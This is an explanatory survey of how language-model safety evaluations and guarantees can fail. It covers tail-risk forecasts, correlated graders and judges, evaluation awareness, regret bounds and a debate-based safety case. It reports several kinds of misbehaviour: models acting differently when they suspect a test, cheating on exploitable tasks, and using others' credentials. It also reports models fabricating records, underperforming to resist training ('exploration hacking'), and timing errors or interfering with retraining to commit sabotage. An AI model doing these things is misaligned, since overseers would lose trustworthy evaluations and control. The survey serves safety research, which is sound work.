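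Small risks can also add up across many queries. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99%. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates each query's risk more efficiently, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds some threshold.

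The reliability of such a forecast depends mostly on whether the tail keeps its shape. The line is fitted to ten points, so a different random test set can change its slope noticeably. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones covers six. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, whereas people trying to misuse a model will adapt to it. If one exact phrase triggers a behaviour and similar phrases don't, the ten highest scores will show no sign of it until somebody types that phrase.

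### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers usually save many checkpoints, test them all and keep the one with the highest score. That score tends to overstate the checkpoint's true performance because it is partly due to luck.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, and each gets a score from 1,000 prompts with independent errors. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best checkpoint scores about 53% on average. There is also a 40% chance that at least one checkpoint has a 95% interval entirely above 50%. Testing the checkpoints on the same prompts makes their errors correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5 the best score averages about 52%.

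With 100,000 prompts, the overestimate of the winning checkpoint's score shrinks to 0.3 points, but the error bar shrinks in proportion. The score is still 1.87 standard errors above its true value, so the usual confidence interval is as misleading as before. Picking the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another fixes this, but only as long as nobody changes the training after looking at the second set.

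### Graders that share the reward model's errors

A language model often grades the answers, and it may have been trained on the same kind of human judgements as the reward model. Suppose both score long answers too highly. Training makes the answers longer, and the grader adds 0.5 to each new answer's score on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the new answers are no better than the old ones, they still win 62% of comparisons instead of 50%. With 100,000 prompts, the margin of error is only 0.3 points, but the estimate is 12 points too high. Evaluation can therefore miss overoptimisation against a reward model when the grader has the same biases.

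Human judgements on a random subset of the prompts can correct an automatic grader's score, if the people judging don't share the grader's bias. The developer averages the difference between the human and automatic verdicts on the subset and adds it to the automatic score. The size of the subset limits the precision of the result. With 500 human verdicts and a grader that disagrees with people on 10% of prompts, the corrected score is uncertain by about 2.8 points either way, however many prompts the grader scores. A score from the 500 human verdicts alone would be uncertain by 4.4 points. If the grader disagrees with people on more than about a quarter of the prompts, this simple correction usually does worse than using the human verdicts alone.

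### When the model suspects a test

Miller's framework needs the test questions to come from the same pool as the situations the model will meet in use. This has only ever been approximately true, because people write test prompts in advance and users do unexpected things. Evaluation awareness in recent models is a harder problem. These models often recognise tests, and they may act differently when they do.

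Let r₁ be the failure rate when the model suspects a test, r₀ the rate when it doesn't, and s the share of cases with suspicion. An evaluation then measures

s · r₁ + (1 − s) · r₀

The same formula gives the failure rate in real use, but with a different value of s. Suppose the model never fails when it suspects a test and fails 1% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 95% of evaluation cases, its failure rate in evaluation is 0.05%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, its failure rate in use is 0.9%, which is 18 times higher. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 0.05% rate more precise.

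The rule of three also gives a weaker bound. Only 500 of 10,000 clean trials would come from a model that didn't suspect a test, so the upper limit on the failure rate for unsuspecting behaviour is 3/500, or 0.6%, rather than the 0.03% calculated from all 10,000. Even 0.6% is optimistic, because those 500 trials aren't a random sample of real situations and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

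A model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm to an evaluation if its behaviour stays the same. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance. Anthropic's audits found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by its model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the published results give neither the direction nor the size of the effect, and a reader needs both to correct a score.

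The available evidence on direction conflicts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated on most of the tests designed to catch cheating, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

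*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compares six models in a safety test and in comparable real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across, and all six models did worse in it than in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases but only 5% to 24% of real ones.

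The likely reason is that the models often misidentified what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly identified respect for warnings as the goal, and in 22.8% of attempts where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because a model trying to resist planted text will also ignore a genuine warning. An intervention supports this explanation. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right goal substantially raised success and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. The real cases matched the test cases only approximately, so part of the gap between them may come from a difference in difficulty.

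According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. A biased test can therefore still help to choose between models, even when its scores misestimate the failure rate.

To get a more representative sample, OpenAI also takes real conversations with identifying details removed and has different models continue them from the same point. A second language model simulates the responses of any software tools. This removes many artificial cues, but inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still show the model that it is being tested. The method also helps little with very rare failures, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, because the rule of three applies to replayed conversations too.

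To find those failures, OpenAI uses auditor agents that keep changing the task until the model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating lost records. Such an audit can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because the auditor deliberately picks bad cases.

The gap between test and use ranged from 10 to 37 points across six models from one company, so subtracting the same amount from every model's test score would not have corrected for it. OpenAI also notes that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to measure the gap again for each new model by checking its behaviour in actual use. These checks may also get harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming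 harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening.

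## Keeping error bounded by retraining during deployment

Tests before release can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. A developer can also judge the model's decisions as it makes them and keep training it on the results, so that the training data come from situations that arise in use. Online learning theory gives an upper bound on the total error of this process, but the bound is useful only if no single error does much harm and the judgements are right on average.

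### Regret

Online learning measures success by regret, the total value lost over a series of decisions compared with a chosen reference model. Let fₜ be the loss at decision t and wₜ the parameters in use at the time. For T decisions, the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) defines

regret = [f₁(w₁) + … + f_T(w_T)] − [f₁(u) + … + f_T(u)]

where u is the one fixed setting of the parameters that would have had the lowest total loss. If the model loses 130 over 1,000 decisions and u would have lost 100, the regret is 30, or 0.03 per decision.

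The simplest method takes one gradient step after every decision. If the losses are convex, its regret after T decisions is at most 1.5·G·D·√T, where G is the maximum length of the gradient and D is the greatest distance between two allowed parameter settings. The average regret therefore shrinks as 1/√T, even if each loss is unlike the ones before it.

A short calculation with a fixed step size α shows why. For a convex loss, one step changes the squared distance between w and u by at most

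−2α·[f(w) − f(u)] + α²G²

When the model does much worse than u, the first term dominates and the step brings w closer to u. The squared distance starts at D² or less and can't fall below zero, so the total regret can't exceed

D²/(2α) + αG²T/2

With α = D/(G√T), this becomes G·D·√T. The textbook's factor of 1.5 comes from step sizes that shrink as 1/√t, which don't require knowing T in advance.

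This calculation doesn't use a probability distribution, so the limit still holds when the kinds of decisions change. The model may do badly for a while after a change, but training on its errors corrects it.

Low regret doesn't ensure high accuracy if the reference model is poor. Suppose the right answer is A for the first half of a deployment and B for the second, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two halves. The best fixed model is then right only half the time. If the inputs do differ between the halves in a way a model can use, a single fixed model can be right throughout, and a system with low regret will be nearly as accurate.

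### Christiano's low-stakes argument

In 2021 Paul Christiano used regret to separate two parts of the alignment problem. He called a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average performance over a long period. He argued that the main difficulty in such a setting is finding a good objective, because retraining handles changes in the distribution.

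Let Uₜ(y) be the expected total value if the model gives answer y at decision t and then acts as an aligned model would. Let ρ be the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two answers. This difference includes all the later damage from a bad answer that even an aligned model couldn't undo.

The next step splits the total loss into separate decisions. Suppose an aligned model would achieve a value of 10. The real model's first decision lowers the best achievable value to 9.8, its second changes nothing, and its third lowers it to 9.7. The total loss of 0.3 is the sum of the three separate losses, since the value still achievable after one decision is the starting point for the next. In general,

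total loss = sum over all t of [Uₜ(aligned answer) − Uₜ(actual answer)]

Every term is at most ρ, and a regret bound applies to their sum. If training follows an unbiased estimate of Uₜ and the loss is convex, the sum grows only as √T.

Retraining also takes time, so data from decision t can affect the model only from decision t + k onwards, where k is the delay. Christiano's target is a total loss within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's. The table sets ρ and the constant factor to 1, and k to 100. Its last column uses a tighter bound of √(kT), which the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives as the optimal rate for convex losses with a constant delay.

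| Decisions | Total loss, at most | Average loss per decision | Average under the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Christiano's bound gives no information for the first 10,000 decisions, because a model that failed every time would also satisfy it. After that, the average failure rate it allows falls, although the total number of failures it allows keeps growing.

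Letting k separate models take turns gives the tighter bound. Each model gets the feedback on its last decision before its next turn. It makes T/k decisions and loses about √(T/k), so together the models lose about k·√(T/k) = √(kT).

Delays also vary in practice, since some answers need slow expert review. For a learner that sees only the loss of the action it took, *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) separates regret into a learning term and a drift term caused by the delay. The drift term grows as the square root of the sum of the delays. If 1% of judgements arrive 10,000 decisions late and the rest arrive almost at once, the drift is about the same as with a constant delay of 100. A developer can therefore tolerate a few very slow reviews.

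The bound doesn't limit when the losses occur. Suppose the model in the table has a total loss of only 40,000 after 900,000 decisions. It could fail completely on 60,000 of the next 100,000 and still be within the limit for a million.

### What the bound requires

Nobody can compute Uₜ exactly, because some consequences take years to appear. Christiano therefore aims only to do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people can work out at the time. Even this requires judges who understand what the model is doing. He warns that a situation can deteriorate through a thousand small steps that people don't understand. Retraining would correct none of these steps, even though each would be low-stakes.

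Neural networks plainly fail the convexity condition. The argument above relied on convexity to guarantee that a step against the gradient tends to move the parameters towards u. Without it, the known convergence rates mostly concern the length of the gradient, and a small gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect something similar from neural networks. First, if gradient descent can't find the best parameters, this limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Second, any satisfactory alignment method needs an argument that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one of equal ability, which is roughly what the regret bound requires. The second reason depends on that argument but does not supply it. Christiano also thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent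 with the theory, and said he would revise his view if others were not.

The bound holds only if the network learns from new data as readily late in deployment as it did early on, and some newer experiments on this are less encouraging. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they trained a copy on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

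Every model eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens. The largest improved by more than 1.5% before declining. Larger models declined later, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size, so scale alone probably postpones the problem without preventing it.

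Abrupt changes seem to cause much of the loss in networks' ability to learn. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, compared sudden and gradual switches between tasks on four artificial image and text problems, and found that networks kept their ability to learn far longer when the change was gradual. A developer facing a sudden change could imitate this by slowly raising the share of new data in training, but the model would also take longer to adapt, and its errors would add up in the meantime. Gradual change may not fully prevent the decline, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw it when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout.

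All of these networks trained on correct targets, so the experiments test whether networks keep learning, not whether training finds an aligned model as easily as an unaligned one.

### A safety case that relies on retraining

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It then returns a research paper, and the datacentre goes back to its original state.

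The agent learns through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. A model that simulates human judges rules on a single small claim at the end, and the ruling determines the reward. The hope is that honest answers win. The argument has four claims:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy | Evidence that the debaters have not left better strategies unexplored |
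| In any such equilibrium, at most a share ε′ of answers is wrong | A proof about the rules of the debate, and tests of the judges |
| During deployment, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, ε | Continued training |
| Errors at the rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

For the third claim, a debate evaluates every answer and action during deployment, and the model retrains every k steps on the same reward as before. Evaluating everything matters because the model could behave differently in situations that spot checks miss.

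Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. If judges pick the wrong side at random in 10% of debates, the honest answer still wins 90% of the time, and training still favours it. But if they always prefer the wrong answer on 10% of topics, training teaches the model those wrong answers, much as a shared length bias would. The simulated judge can add systematic errors, so the case needs evidence about both the human judges and the simulated one.

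For a version of the argument with continuous losses, they suggest a bound of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With the same numbers as before and ε′ = 0.01, the average loss is at most 0.11 after a million decisions, 0.02 after 100 million and 0.011 after 10 billion. Faster retraining lowers the first term sooner, but the bound on the average never falls below 0.01.

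The fourth claim depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose sabotage requires 30 bad actions within one run of 1,000 actions, and the error rate is 1%. If errors are independent, a run has about 10 on average, and the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million. But the error rate would also be 1% if the model behaved perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth. UK AISI calls this the worst case for such guarantees, because a sufficiently advanced model could choose when to make its errors. Retraining could stop a bad run after about k actions, but only if the judges recognised the actions as bad.

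### Repeated checks

The finished paper undergoes a stricter test, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it n times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

If one check misses 10% of flawed papers and the checks err independently, five checks together miss 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if half of those misses come from flaws the checker never catches, five checks or even a hundred will still miss 5% of flawed papers. Extra checks also reject more sound papers. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a sound paper passes five checks 77% of the time and twenty checks only 36% of the time.

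Experiments with language models as judges show how far from independent their errors can be. A standard formula converts n judges into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)·c]

where c is the average correlation between two judges' errors. However many judges one adds, the result stays below 1/c. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to several panels.

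| Panel | Judges | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompt styles (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In Kohli's main test, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

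The effective number describes how much a panel's average vote varies, and doesn't predict how accurate its majority will be. The mixed panel of eleven had the highest effective number in the table, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges.

The most relevant result for a single checker that repeats its own debate comes from two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed of their training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and the second judge raised the panel's effective number by only 0.11. Repeated debates share even the seed, so they may be less independent than the two judges were. Before relying on n checks, a developer can run them on papers with known flaws and count how often all n miss the same flaw.

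Whole safety assessments have the same weakness. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model is safe. If all ten share one wrong assumption about how models work, treating them as separate evidence makes the risk look far too low.

### Objections and replies

A low average error is not enough if a single error can be irreversible. Suppose the average risk of catastrophe per decision over T decisions is 1/√T. Over a million decisions, that average is only 0.001, but the expected number of catastrophes is 1,000. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore require the total extra risk, not just the average, to go to zero as the planned number of decisions grows.

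In the worst case, an agent provably either keeps asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, the total extra risk and the share of decisions that need help can both go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method, in which the agent acts alone in familiar situations and otherwise asks. This method suits a robot with a competent human operator better than an agent whose work no mentor fully understands.

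Buhl and colleagues agree that their argument fails when stakes are high. They suggest judging many candidate actions before the agent carries one out. This could lower the error rate further, but they don't expect it to solve the problem completely.

Another gap is that the first claim requires training to converge to an equilibrium, and Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that it will. Their evidence comes from much simpler games that a computer can solve efficiently. They hope future theory will cover realistic training methods.

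A model may also fail to explore. Training can't reinforce a strategy that the model never samples, and a debater might deliberately hold back a good counterargument. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to underperform selectively could resist reinforcement learning, and that current frontier models sometimes reason about doing so when they know enough about their training. One proposed test keeps the prover fixed and trains the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward hardly drops, the estimator probably wasn't holding back strong objections. Marie Buhl, replying to critics as Marie_DB, says nobody knows yet whether any of the proposed tests will work.

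She also calls the low-stakes premise the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might persuade staff to relax the rules, or interfere with the retraining inside the datacentre. Retraining could also raise the stakes by making the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to commit sabotage. She replies that there may be a period when other safeguards can handle these problems, and that debate would be valuable then for catching subtler sabotage.

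*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can stay honest and follow the rules yet still disclose information it shouldn't through the transcript.

### Unsolved problems and progress in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of the work on this safety case took place, publishes the gaps as research problems. AISI's *Learning Theory* asks how to keep the error rate at ε during deployment, since online training limits only the average error rate, and how to detect that training has stopped at a local minimum. It also asks whether a model could decline risky questions while keeping its total regret bounded, and how quickly models forget safety constraints during further fine-tuning. For errors that all judges share, AISI proposes looking for debate rules that stop the prover from consulting people on questions they tend to get wrong, even if nobody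 knows in advance which questions those are.

In earlier versions of debate, a dishonest debater could win with an argument whose flaw neither side could find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives rules under which an honest estimator can still win against such an argument. For the method to be useful as well as safe, the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims that support it.

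Judging every answer may also take less human time than it seems. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for a computation written as a circuit with s elementary steps, a judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of a well-designed debate. For a billion steps, that is about 33 bits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also looks for protocols that require few human judgements. These results assume that the debaters play well, and because the judge inspects so few bits, a systematic error in judging any of them can decide the outcome.

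Researchers have made less progress on convergence. In 2026, members of the institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded Sequent, a nonprofit. Geoffrey Irving soon announced that it would be called Resolution. According to its founding statement, guarantees of convergence to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. The founders plan to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't aim to prove the guarantees for neural networks themselves.
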